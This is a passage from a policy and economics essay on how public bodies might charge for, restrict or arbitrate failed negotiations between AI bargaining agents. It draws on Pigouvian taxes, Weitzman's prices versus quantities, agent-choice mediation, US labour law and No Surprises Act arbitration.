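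The measurement objection has since prevailed in Washington. In May 2025, Clark told federal agencies to stop putting a money value on damage from greenhouse gases because the uncertainties "are too great" (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, 2025). Clark argued that such figures mislead the public when set beside costs that agencies can measure properly. The next month, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal limits on carbon pollution from power plants, and its analysis put no value on the extra climate damage (Chemnick, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, 2025).

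Clark has a point about false precision, and an agency can address it by publishing a range. But an agency that leaves the damage out of a cost-benefit comparison counts it as zero, which is lower than about 99 per cent of the estimates that Tol collected. Not knowing whether a lapsed contract costs patients $200,000 or $1 million is a poor reason for a public body to treat the cost as zero.

Breakdowns are easier to value than carbon in one respect, because their harm comes sooner. A hospital that runs out of fluid suffers most of its loss within weeks, whereas estimates of climate damage depend heavily on how much weight people give to the distant future. In Tol's data, raising the yearly discount for impatience by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by $66 per tonne of carbon.

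In other respects, the harm from breakdowns is harder to price than the harm from pollution. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the same price can apply to every source. A failed negotiation over office chairs may hurt no outsiders, and a failed attempt to fix prices helps them. A single average for all breakdowns would therefore be wrong in nearly every case, and would sometimes penalise people whose agents failed to reach a harmful agreement. The public body would need separate averages for narrow classes of negotiation, such as medical supplies or public transport, and only a few classes currently have any data.

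Where such averages exist, the public body doesn't need to determine the harm or fault in each breakdown. Suppose a lapse in medical supplies costs outsiders $50,000 on average, and that agents built on GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 fail as often in real supply talks as they did in the test. In 1,000 negotiations where a deal is possible, the GLM-5.1 agents would have 49 breakdowns and the Claude Opus 4.6 agents would have 7. The extra 42 would cost outsiders $2.1 million, or $2,100 per negotiation. This calculation can't help a government negotiating a single ceasefire, because there is no failure rate to measure, yet the loss to outsiders may be greatest in such cases.

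## Would charging principals for breakdowns work?

Once a public body has an average figure for the harm from a class of breakdowns, it can bill principals in two ways. A principal pays a breakdown charge whenever its bargain breaks down, and a design charge whenever it deploys a hard agent, whether or not the talks succeed. Under the assumptions of the medical-supply example, the breakdown charge would be $50,000 for each lapsed contract, and the design charge would be $2,100 for each negotiation in which a firm used GLM-5.1 instead of Claude Opus 4.6.

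### Charging for the breakdown

In the worked example with soft and hard agents, each breakdown costs outsiders 60. Suppose each principal pays a charge of x per breakdown. A principal facing a hard agent expects 35 − 0.3x if it sends a hard agent and 31.5 − 0.1x if it sends a soft one, so it prefers the soft one once x is above 17.5. A principal facing a soft agent expects 58.5 − 0.1x if it sends a hard agent and 49 − 0.02x if it sends a soft one, so it prefers the hard one until x reaches 118.75.

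| Charge on each principal | Hard against hard | Soft against hard | Hard against soft | Soft against soft | Agents chosen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 | 31.5 | 58.5 | 49 | Both hard | 52 |
| 60 | 17 | 25.5 | 52.5 | 47.8 | One hard, one soft | 84 |
| 120 | −1 | 19.5 | 46.5 | 46.6 | Both soft | 96.8 |

The totals treat the charge as money that passes from the principals to the public, so paying it is not a loss to society.

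The textbook charge equals the outsiders' loss, which is 60 here. It cuts the breakdown rate from 30 per cent to 10 per cent and recovers 32 of the 44.8 lost in total because the principals chose hard agents. But it also turns the game into Chicken, and the total is still 12.8 below what two soft agents would produce. If the principals choose at the same time and have no way to settle who should give way, in equilibrium each sends a hard agent about 36 per cent of the time, and two hard agents meet in about one bargain in eight.

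The charge falls short because it corrects only one of the three effects that the principal ignores. A principal that sends a hard agent against a soft one pays for the 4.8 that outsiders lose, but the hard agent's advantage was 9.5, so 4.7 remains. Most of that advantage comes from taking a larger share from the other principal, which a charge for harm to outsiders doesn't reduce.

Raising the charge above 118.75 would solve the problem, but nearly half of such a charge would be unrelated to outsiders. A public body would have to defend that part as a service to the principals. It could do so in this example, because with a charge of 120 each principal expects 46.6 after paying, compared with 35 when there is no charge and both send hard agents.

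The example also suggests that errors in measuring harm may matter less than one would expect. Any charge between 17.5 and 118.75 leads to one hard agent and one soft one, so a public body that estimated the outsiders' loss at 30 or 110 would get the same choice of agents as one that knew it was 60. This is because the principals can choose only between a hard agent and a soft one. If they could adjust hardness by degrees, each error would change their choice a little.

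### Charging for the agent

A hard agent is worth 9.5 more to its principal than a soft one when the opponent is soft, and 3.5 more when the opponent is hard. A design charge above 9.5 therefore makes the soft agent the better choice in both cases. Both principals then send soft agents, so the total rises to 96.8 and neither pays the charge.

Design charges are not inherently stronger than breakdown charges. The 9.5 is the expected cost of the extra breakdowns at the higher threshold (8 per cent of 118.75). A design charge of 4.8, the harm a hard agent does to outsiders when it meets a soft one, would leave one hard agent in place, as the breakdown charge of 60 does.

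The two charges differ more in who pays. Even soft agents fail one time in fifty, so a breakdown charge of 120 costs each of two principals with soft agents 2.4 per bargain on average, while a design charge costs them nothing. With a design charge, the public body also doesn't have to decide whether a particular impasse was a breakdown, but somebody has to test the agents to determine which are hard. The charge must also grow with the stakes. If the surplus were 1,000 instead of 100, a hard agent would be worth 95 more to its principal than a soft one, and a charge of 10 would be too small to deter its use.

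A design charge also gives principals no reason to take other precautions. Two cooperating principals with soft agents would still turn down the mediator who costs 1.3, because they already owe no charge. A breakdown charge would lead them to hire the mediator. The public body could use both charges. If each principal paid 30 per breakdown, the advantage of a hard agent over a soft one would fall to at most 7.1, and a design charge slightly above 7.1 would remove it.

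### Who should pay, and how much?

If two principals split a charge of 60, neither has enough reason to prevent a breakdown. Similarly, the Shapley share of 8.4 was less than the 12 that switching to a soft agent would have saved outsiders. Principals who act separately must each be charged the outsiders' full loss, so the public body collects 120 when outsiders have lost 60.

The economist Bengt Holmström found the same problem inside firms, and Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Each member of a team chooses how hard to work, but the employer can see only what the team produces. If one member slacks and output falls by $100, the employer can't tell who was responsible, so deterring slacking requires cutting every member's pay by about $100. For a team of five, that is about $500 in total. A team that always divides exactly what it produces can't do this, because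 it has only $100 less to divide. Border proves that no such division can lead everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team.

Letting some money leave the team solves this problem. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) has someone outside the team run such schemes. A public body could do this for principals, but returning the surplus to the same two firms after each breakdown would cancel the incentive.

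A pair that already cooperates needs a smaller charge because it counts both members' charges when deciding how much to spend on avoiding a breakdown. If each member owes 60 for a breakdown, lowering its chance by one percentage point is worth 2.2 to the pair (1.0 in surplus and 1.2 in avoided charges) but only 1.6 to everyone together. The pair would therefore pay 2.0 for a mediator who achieves that reduction, 0.4 more than the reduction is worth. A total charge of 60 for the pair would make the reduction worth 1.6 to the pair as well.

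A public body can't easily tell the two kinds of pair apart, and every pair would like the lower charge. One possible solution is to offer it only to principals who, before any breakdown occurs, commit to soft agents and prove that those agents cooperate by letting the public body inspect them.

A charge can also improve what the parties do before they start bargaining. *Can Coasean bargaining justify Pigouvian taxation?* (Rosenkranz and Schmitz, 2006) shows this for a producer who can put effort into a good before agreeing a price. Suppose the effort costs the producer 45 and raises the good's value to the buyer from 40 to 100. A contract can't reward the effort directly because no court can verify it. The parties later split the value evenly, so the producer would get only another 30 from the effort and doesn't make it. Giving the buyer an option to purchase at 100 doesn't help, because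 the buyer can let it expire and bargain afresh. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents have the same problem.

Rosenkranz and Schmitz propose a tax on the buyer of half the difference between 100 and the price the buyer pays. A buyer who reaches no deal owes the full 50. Each extra dollar for the producer now costs the buyer only 50 cents, so the price of the better good rises from 50 to 100 and the price of the worse one from 20 to 40. The effort is then worth 60 to the producer, which is enough for the producer to make it. At a price of 100, the tax is zero.

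In that model the missing effort hurts the buyer, not an outsider, so the result doesn't directly support charging principals to protect the hospital. But like that effort, a principal's choice of agent comes before the talks and would be hard for a court to verify. Holmström's limit also applies to the model. If the government always had to balance its budget between the same two parties, they would recognize this and behave as if the tax didn't exist.

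### Charges that researchers have proposed for AI

Governments have no existing scheme of this kind to copy, but researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed charges for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry mainly that many limited agents could together amount to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They would confine agents to monitored markets and, among many other safeguards, charge them for harm they cause others. For example, an agent might fill a shared database with near-duplicates, which makes every other agent's searches more expensive and less accurate. The database would charge a higher fee the more a new entry resembles what it already holds.

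Their proposal for a tiny tax on each interaction between agents is more relevant to bargaining. Sending offers is so easy for an agent that it can try to wear the other side down with thousands of them. Tomašev and colleagues would use the tax to deter such brute-force negotiation, although they warn that it carries risks. One risk is that it would also discourage patient bargaining. Two agents looking for a price that suits both firms have to exchange offers, and a fee on each offer gives them a reason to stop sooner. An agent that makes one extreme demand and then leaves would pay the least. An interaction tax may suit a crowded market, where each message slows everyone else down, but it's a poor substitute for a breakdown charge.

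Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to put up a deposit before they take on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to an insurance pool or to the party the agent harmed. Software can easily set up such arrangements, as *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out in a discussion of bonds that agents lose if they leave an agreement. A deposit guarantees that a small firm can pay for the harm its agent does. But most hard agents would keep their deposits under this test, because refusing an offer is not malicious and usually not negligent. A deposit would work as a breakdown charge only if agents lost it regardless of fault. It would also tie up cash. At 6 per cent a year, a $600,000 deposit costs a firm $3,000 for each month it stays in place.

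*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a wider survey, lists things a government could tax, including electricity, water, computing power, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and AI-related profits. All are easier to measure than an agent's readiness to walk away, but none distinguishes a hard agent from a soft one. A tax on tokens would, like an interaction tax, fall most heavily on agents that keep talking.

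The survey is more useful on how to run a charge. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, when other kinds of regulation often need more votes. But Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on, that they may move the taxed activity to another country, and that the money reaches the people harmed only if the law earmarks it for them. Relocation is a serious risk with bargaining agents, since software can move abroad in minutes. A charge on the supply contract should therefore depend on where the fluid is delivered, because the hospital stays in the same place wherever the firms run their agents.

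### Letting outsiders bargain too

The forty hospitals in the earlier discussion of Coase couldn't bargain with the two firms because organising them would have cost too much. AI agents might change that. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines everyone having an agent that bargains for them in the background, based on their preferences. The agents of people on a street with an asthmatic child would ask a delivery lorry for a higher price to drive through, and the lorry's agent would pay it or choose another route. Ten thousand people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for putting up with more pollution. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, sees this as an alternative to much of today's regulation.

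The idea looks attractive at first for the supply contract. The firms turned down a $5,000 precaution that was worth $2,000 to them and $6,000 to the hospitals. Forty hospitals could cover the remaining $3,000 by paying $75 each. Nobody would hire a lawyer to arrange a $75 payment, but an agent might arrange it for pennies. The hospitals would get the protection without any public body having to estimate their losses.

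Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that AI agents could sharply reduce the cost of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing contracts. They describe a small working case in which Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for websites, lets site owners, who bear the cost of the extra traffic, set a price for each visit by an AI agent. But they also warn that agents can make everyone worse off even when each person has good reason to use one. For example, job applicants who use AI to send hundreds of tailored letters can leave employers unable to pick out the best candidates.

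AI agents are expected to bargain for longer than people do and to run many negotiations at once, because an agent's time costs little. That could give two agents more chances to find a deal before a contract runs out. It could also remove one of the pressures to settle, since tired people sometimes compromise just to go home. If the old contract has already lapsed, the hospital pays for each extra day of bargaining.

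Even with cheaper negotiation, each hospital would still prefer that the other thirty-nine paid. Krier proposes a remedy for sellers who hold out for too much money. Each homeowner in a group would privately tell a program the least they would accept from a developer, and the program would turn these figures into a single offer. Anyone who kept naming huge figures would owe a regular fee in proportion to them. This might restrain sellers who exaggerate, but the hospitals are buyers. A hospital that claims to need little fluid will benefit from the precaution anyway if the others pay for it, and a fee that rises with the stated figure would encourage it to claim even less.

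Large numbers of agents can also fail to agree. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a dozen agents asking for a licence to the same work at the same time. The creator's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises its price, and all twelve walk away, even though some price would have suited everybody. Bringing forty hospitals into the supply talks would add forty parties whose bargaining could fail in the same way.

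Even free negotiation wouldn't help if the parties couldn't check what they were paying for. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this argument about firms that replace workers with AI and so shrink the demand on which all firms depend. Each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do, and its rivals can't verify how much it has automated, so an agreement to hold back doesn't last. Likewise, hospitals that pay the manufacturer to use a soft agent need a way to confirm that it did. Inspecting the agent's code would help where the firms allow it, but it's too early to say how reliable such contracts will be. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) calls contracts that AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves largely unexplored.

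If the hospitals paid the firms, the firms would also face the same temptation as Coase's cattle-raiser, and software makes it as easy to demand money from forty hospitals as from one. And when agents do agree, their agreement might hurt those they left out. *Does the grand coalition form?* notes that a coalition of agents can be efficient for its members and a cartel to everyone else.

Krier accepts that such bargaining has limits. Somebody must first decide whether the street's residents have a right to clean air or the lorry driver has a right to pass, because that determines who pays and affects who can afford what. Courts still have to enforce the deals. Poorer people may need publicly funded agents, and no market can put a price on a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. On balance, bargaining by outsiders looks most promising where there are few of them, they know about the talks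 and they can inspect the agents. A regional hospital group meets those conditions better than several thousand patients do.

Combining this kind of bargaining with a charge can also go wrong. If a cooperating pair already owes 60 per breakdown and the hospitals offer up to another 60 to avoid one, the pair has a reason to spend 2.2 to prevent an expected loss of 1.6. Economists know this double counting as the Buchanan–Stubblebine–Turvey theorem. But MacKenzie and Ohndorf (2016), in *Coasean bargaining in the presence of Pigouvian taxation*, find that bargaining with a tax already in place may do better when people have to spend money fighting over who holds the rights.

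### How a charge could backfire

Some bargains ought to fail. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom, and the hospital could restore the files itself for $150,000. Any ransom below that sum would leave both sides better off than no deal, so a refusal counts as a breakdown. With a breakdown charge of $100,000, the hospital would pay up to $250,000. The criminals would pay nothing if the bargain failed, because nobody could find them to collect the charge. Yet outsiders gain when the hospital refuses, since each ransom paid makes the next attack more profitable. E is therefore negative, and the right charge is zero or less.

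If the law exempted bargains in which one side threatens to cause a loss unless it is paid, it would also exempt bargains with a union that threatens to strike or a supplier that threatens to stop deliveries. That would leave little to charge for. The law could exempt only bargains involving unlawful threats, which would cover ransomware and blackmail, but a firm whose supplier lawfully threatens to ruin it would still be charged for refusing.

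A milder version of this problem arises whenever one side can escape the charge. Suppose two principals divide a surplus of 100 so that each gains equally from the deal. Without a charge, each gets 50. Now suppose a breakdown would cost the first principal 60 and the second nothing, perhaps because the second is in a country that doesn't enforce the charge. By agreeing, they gain 160 between them, the surplus of 100 plus the avoided charge of 60. An equal gain of 80 each leaves the first principal with 20 and the second with 80, so the charge has shifted 30 from the first to the second.

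An equal charge can put more pressure on the poorer party to give in. A $300,000 bill might spoil a large manufacturer's quarterly results but bankrupt a small distributor. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmström's scheme, which relies on members who don't mind risk, doesn't generally work for risk-averse members. Poorer principals may also have weaker agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

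A public body could charge smaller firms less, but a small firm's agent can do as much harm as a large one's, and the lower charge would give the small firm less reason to prevent that harm. A design charge is easier on small firms, because a small firm with a soft agent owes nothing. But a rich rival could still pay the charge and send a hard agent to bargain with that firm. In the worked example, the rival would win 65 per cent of the surplus whenever the two sides agreed.

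Firms might also avoid a breakdown charge by signing meaningless deals. The manufacturer and distributor could agree on the sale of a single bag of fluid, or on a contract that either may cancel the next morning. Rosenkranz and Schmitz assume that audits and penalties prevent a related evasion, in which a buyer and seller reduce the tax by reporting a higher price than the buyer paid. For the supply contract, it would be better to charge for interrupted deliveries, which the hospital can confirm, than for the failure to sign, because the firms would then gain nothing from a sham deal.

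A charge that applied only to failed talks would also give firms a reason not to negotiate. Suppose a new supplier sees a 10 per cent chance of a deal worth 50 to it, and a public body charges 60 for every impasse because it can't identify breakdowns. The supplier expects to gain 5 and pay 54, so it doesn't enter talks, and the distributor remains dependent on its old supplier. Limiting the charge to contract renewals would avoid much of this harm, because newcomers could negotiate without risking a charge. It would still cover the contracts that customers such as the hospital depend on most, which are those already running.

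### When a rule is better than a charge

The public body could limit breakdowns instead of charging for them, for example by requiring agents to close at least 98 per cent of the possible deals in a standard test. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should prefer a limit to a charge. If the regulator has full information, the choice makes no difference, because for every limit some charge produces the same result. The choice matters when the regulator doesn't know what it will cost firms to comply.

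Suppose a group of suppliers can reduce their breakdown rate, and each percentage point costs them $1,000 more than the one before. The public body sets either a charge or a limit that would be right if its cost estimate were correct, but each point turns out to cost $2,000 more than estimated. Under a limit, the suppliers still cut the rate by the planned amount, however expensive that is. Under a charge, they cut it by two percentage points less than planned, because they stop when the cost of another point reaches the charge.

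Whether the charge or the limit works better depends on how harm grows as breakdowns become more common. If every breakdown does the same damage, suppliers should respond to the higher costs by cutting prevention by two points, as the charge leads them to do, and the charge is better by $2,000. Now suppose that the benefit of preventing another point drops by $3,000 with each point already prevented. Damage then mounts quickly when breakdowns are more common than planned, and suppliers should cut prevention by only half a point. The charge still leads them to cut it by two points, while the limit allows no cut, so the limit is closer to the right level and is better by $4,000.

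Weitzman puts this into a formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit:

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Here σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of preventing one more point. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises (1,000 in the example), and B″ is the rate at which the benefit of another point changes (zero in the first case and −3,000 in the second). The charge is better when Δ is positive. The limit is better exactly when the benefit of another point falls faster than its cost rises. The regulator's uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect Δ, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

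One of Weitzman's examples of where limits work better than prices is a rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. A price for flights might bring too few, and people would die. He also describes a factory that runs short of a special ball bearing, where the loss is much larger than the value of the missing bearings because machines and materials stand idle all along the line. Similarly, a hospital can get through one late delivery of fluid with what it has in stock, but if several suppliers fail in the same month, operating theatres and staff stand idle. This is a reason to set a limit on breakdowns in medical supply, whereas a charge may suit office furniture, where each lapse does about the same small amount of harm to outsiders, if any.

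A charge also becomes more attractive when many firms have different and unrelated costs, because those that can prevent breakdowns cheaply will do more and the others less, whereas a uniform limit treats them all alike. A charge therefore suits a platform with thousands of small traders better than a market with two large suppliers. Separate governments don't need to choose the same method. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that when governments' uncertainties are unrelated, each can choose between a charge and a limit based on its own costs and benefits, even though pollution crosses borders and each is reacting to the others.

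Practical difficulties can outweigh the formula. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where nobody can measure how much pollution seeps into nearby water but an inspector can easily check that the owner has installed the right equipment. Similarly, working out whether an impasse between AI agents was a breakdown, and how much it harmed patients, may take months of reruns and hospital records, while checking whether an agent has passed a standard test takes minutes. The test is useful only if agents that pass it also reach more deals in real negotiations.

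## Which rules could limit the agents principals deploy or how they bargain?

A public body or platform can also restrict principals without charging them. It can limit which agents they send, or leave that choice to them and regulate the bargaining, for example by making both sides keep talking or accept an arbitrator's decision. Limits on agents are still mostly theoretical. Rules on bargaining are much older, and governments have applied them to strikes and, more recently, to medical bills.

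### Taking agents off the list

Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* studies the agent-choice game, which principals play before their agents bargain. Each principal picks a model, a prompt and any tools, and its payoff depends on what the other principal picks. The worked example with soft and hard agents has the same structure. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator, such as the platform that hosts the talks, should step in at this stage.

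In the main example, two principals send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second principal can add a tool that looks up market prices. The table shows each side's payoff after costs, with the first principal's listed first.

| Second principal | First: strong | First: cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
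| Strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first principal does better with the cheap model whatever the second does, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. If the platform forbids the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but the total rises to 8.47.

The paper's appendix illustrates this gain with two cheap models. The tool raises the surplus from 10 to 10.24 but costs 0.91 to run, a net loss of 0.67. The second principal pays for it anyway because it increases that principal's share from 45 to 53 per cent. The ban therefore saves money that one side was spending to take a larger share from the other, but the example doesn't show that it would prevent any breakdowns.

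The ban also leaves the second principal slightly worse off, with 3.85 instead of 3.90. The first gains 0.72, so it could easily compensate the second. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that mediators could be required to leave nobody worse off, and this ban would not meet that requirement without a side payment.

In the worked example, forbidding hard agents would give each principal 49 instead of 35, and nobody would have to calculate a charge. But a platform can't switch off hardness as easily as a price tool, because a principal can make an agent harder with a few words in its prompt. The platform would have to test each agent as its principal had set it up.

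Madmon and Tennenholtz also build an agent-choice game from real results in GLEE, a benchmark in which language models take turns making offers. Its dozens of conditions vary how much delay reduces payoffs, the number of rounds and what each side knows. When the principals can choose from 13 models, the only equilibrium is for the side that makes the first offer to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models, excluding the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash, the principals settle on a different pair and their combined payoff rises by about 11 per cent.

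Leaving out Gemini 1.5 Flash is essential. If it stays on the list, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides choose it and neither gains by switching alone, and their combined payoff is lower than with no restriction. A platform that shortens its list therefore has to predict which of the remaining models principals will choose, and do so again whenever a developer releases a new one.

A platform can also steer principals without removing any models. In one scheme, it picks a pair of models at random, with known odds, and recommends one to each principal. For some pairs it adds a small voucher, such as a discount on computing, which a principal receives only if both follow the recommendation. This raises the combined payoff by about 30 per cent, or about 20 per cent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

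Some promised payments cost nothing. For example, suppose two principals must choose between free-form and structured messages, and both lose if their choices don't match. A platform promises each a bonus for using free-form messages if the other does not. Both then choose free-form messages, so the platform pays no bonus.

This works only for outcomes that neither principal would want to leave. In the worked example, if both principals use soft agents, either would gain 9.5 by switching to a hard one, so the platform would have to pay slightly more than 9.5 for every soft agent. It could recover the money with a flat joining fee of the same size, which would still leave each principal with 49.

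None of these totals includes outsiders. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can hurt people outside the game, such as developers whose models lose business, and suggest adding them as players. A public body could add the hospital in the same way, but it would need to know how often each pair of agents fails to agree, and the paper reports only average payoffs. The models in the two equilibria date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

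A platform that earns a fee on each completed deal already has some reason to drop agents that often fail to reach one, but it would have the same reason to keep agents that are good at fixing prices.

### Keeping agents free to give way

A rule could let principals choose agents that bargain hard but bar them from making those agents unable to concede. Hammond and colleagues list limiting the power to commit and keeping humans in the loop among the directions for research on commitment problems. Limits on commitment would weaken Schelling's tactic of sending an agent that can't back down.

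For the supply contract, the rule might require each firm to keep someone on call until the contract expires who can change its agent's limit. The agents were only $40,000 apart on the last day, so either person could have saved the deal by changing the limit. The rule would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check that the override works without deciding how hard an agent should bargain.

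It would not prevent every breakdown. A person on call can refuse to answer, or can be as stubborn as the agent.

A ban on commitments could also block useful ones. If a manufacturer's agent commits to refusing any price below $4.52 million, keeping that commitment can cause a breakdown, whereas keeping a commitment to accept any price above $4.45 million can't. A rule could therefore forbid only commitments to refuse, but that would also block Tennenholtz's program, which depends on refusing to cooperate with anything but an exact copy of itself. An exception for such programs would preserve that cooperation, though someone would have to inspect each program before allowing it.

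### Duties to keep bargaining

Since 1935, US labour law has required most private employers to bargain with their workers' unions, and since 1947 it has required unions to do the same. Both sides must meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith, but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. If one side refuses to bargain, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to, but the Supreme Court held in 1970 that the board cannot force either side to accept a particular term.

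The General Electric case shows how hard it is to apply this duty to a tough negotiator. For years the company made unions what it called a fair and firm offer, promoted it directly to employees, and refused to improve it unless the union produced new facts. The board ruled that GE broke the law in the 1960 negotiations, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1969. The court condemned the company's conduct as a whole, but left employers free to hold firm on a position they honestly believed in.

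An AI agent could easily appear to meet a duty to bargain in good faith by making a thousand offers that each move by a dollar. But an investigator could read the agent's instructions and rerun the talks, whereas the National Labor Relations Board had to infer General Electric's attitude from its behaviour. The board also treats sending a negotiator with no authority to make a deal as evidence of bad faith. That part of the labour-law standard fits AI agents well, because sending an agent whose limits nobody can change is much the same thing.

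The law also requires a side that wants to end or change a labour contract to give 60 days' notice, or 90 in health care, and forbids strikes and lockouts in the meantime. AI agents that can exchange thousands of offers in an hour hardly need 60 days to bargain, but the people around them might. With two months' warning, the hospital could find another source of fluid, and managers at the two firms could notice that the talks were going badly. Warning may not be enough, though, since more patients died during nurses' strikes in New York even though hospitals had at least ten days' notice of each one.

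When a strike or lockout threatens national health or safety, the president can ask a federal court to stop it for up to 80 days. George W. Bush used this power in October 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports after a lockout of about ten days, and the two sides reached a tentative agreement the following month. The court considers the harm to the country and doesn't have to find either side at fault, which makes this one of the few rules that depend directly on what outsiders could lose.

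A similar order could keep the supply contract running at the old price for 80 days. If that price were between $4.4 million and $4.6 million, both firms would gain from the extension, and the hospital would have its fluid. But agents that could count on an extension would have little reason to settle before the original deadline. If the old price were below the manufacturer's costs, the order would also make the manufacturer pay for the hospital's protection.

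### Letting an arbitrator decide

The supply can continue if an arbitrator sets the terms whenever talks fail. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any terms. If both sides expect a compromise halfway between their positions, each gains by making an extreme demand and refusing to move. In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed a remedy now called final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's last offer without changing it. Major League Baseball has used this method for salary disputes since 1974.

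Suppose the manufacturer and the distributor go to final-offer arbitration. Both expect the arbitrator to pick the offer closer to the price he or she considers fair, and both think that price is equally likely to be anywhere between $4.4 million and $4.6 million. If the manufacturer asks for m and the distributor offers d, the manufacturer wins when the fair price is above (m + d)/2. Raising m earns the manufacturer more if it wins but makes winning less likely, and the distributor faces the same trade-off when it lowers d. The two effects balance for both firms when the manufacturer asks for $4.6 million and the distributor offers $4.4 million.

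The final offers therefore end up at opposite ends of the range. Each firm expects an average price of $4.5 million, so if neither minds risk, settling at that price saves them only the cost of the hearing. Final-offer arbitration discourages demands that no arbitrator would think fair, but the parties still need a reason to avoid the hearing, such as high fees or a fear of losing.

Experimental evidence also suggests that arbitration weakens efforts to settle. Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel (1992), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had people bargain with and without an arbitrator. Disputes were much less common without one, when failing to agree meant losing everything. Final-offer arbitration did no better than conventional arbitration at reducing disputes.

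Outsiders can still be better off with more failed bargains if each one does less damage. Suppose arbitration doubled the failure rate of the two hard agents in the worked example to 60 per cent, but kept supplies moving, so that outsiders lost only 5 from each failure. The outsiders' expected loss would fall from 18 to 3.

### How the No Surprises Act protects patients

The No Surprises Act, which the US Congress passed in 2020, applies this approach to medical bills. When an insured patient receives emergency care from a hospital or doctor outside the insurer's network, the insurer and the provider have no agreed price. Before the Act, the provider could often bill the patient for whatever the insurer didn't pay. The Act forbids this and limits the patient's share to what they would have paid for in-network care. Hoadley and Watts say in *The Substantial Costs Of The No Surprises Act Arbitration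 Process* that research shows the Act eliminated most such bills.

The insurer and provider then negotiate over the rest, and if they fail, either can go to final-offer arbitration. The Act protects the patient, who is the third party here, because a failed negotiation no longer leads to a large bill. It doesn't require the insurer or provider to bargain less aggressively than before.

Arbitration suits these disputes because the treatment has already taken place and only the price is in question. But the parties to a supply contract sometimes should not make a deal. If the manufacturer needs at least $4.7 million and the distributor can buy elsewhere for $4.6 million, an arbitrator who had to choose between their offers would impose a loss on one of them, so the arbitrator would need the power to let the contract end.

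Federal agencies expected about 22,000 disputes a year under the No Surprises Act. Insurers and providers started about 2.56 million in 2025, according to *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. They started another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026, Hoadley and Watts report in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than $22.4 Billion*.

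Hoadley and Watts cite insurance-industry figures suggesting that providers accept the insurer's first payment for about 76 per cent of claims, negotiate a higher one for about 18 per cent, and go to arbitration over the remaining 6 per cent. On those figures, three-quarters of the payments that providers contest still end in a settlement, so the earlier numbers don't show that negotiation has collapsed. Nobody knows what share would settle if arbitration were not available.

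Providers have a strong incentive to use arbitration. CMS reports that they won about 85 per cent of decisions in the second half of 2025. According to Hoadley and Watts, the median award when providers won in 2025 was 445 per cent of the insurer's median in-network rate for the service, while insurers generally offered close to the in-network rate. In the model of final-offer arbitration above, a side that kept losing would make better offers until it won about half the time. Insurers may be unwilling to raise their offers because that could encourage providers to ask for more on the claims that never reach arbitration.

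The arbitrators' own incentives may also matter. Arbitration firms are paid only for eligible disputes, and providers have the first say in which firm hears a case. In the last quarter of 2025, Island Peer Review Organization ruled for providers 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for Medical Evaluators of Texas. Differences between their cases could explain part of that gap. In November 2026 the government refused to recertify two of the 17 firms, including Island, according to *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators*, an article from the dispute-resolution institute CPR.

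Hoadley and Watts estimate that the system cost $16.6 billion in 2025 and $22.4 billion over its first four years. About $15.6 billion of the four-year total is awards above in-network rates, a transfer from insurers to providers. The remaining $6.9 billion or so is the cost of preparing, administering and deciding cases, so it is the part that is most clearly a real loss. That figure relies on an official estimate that each dispute costs the parties $857 in paperwork, which may now be too high if software does much of the paperwork.

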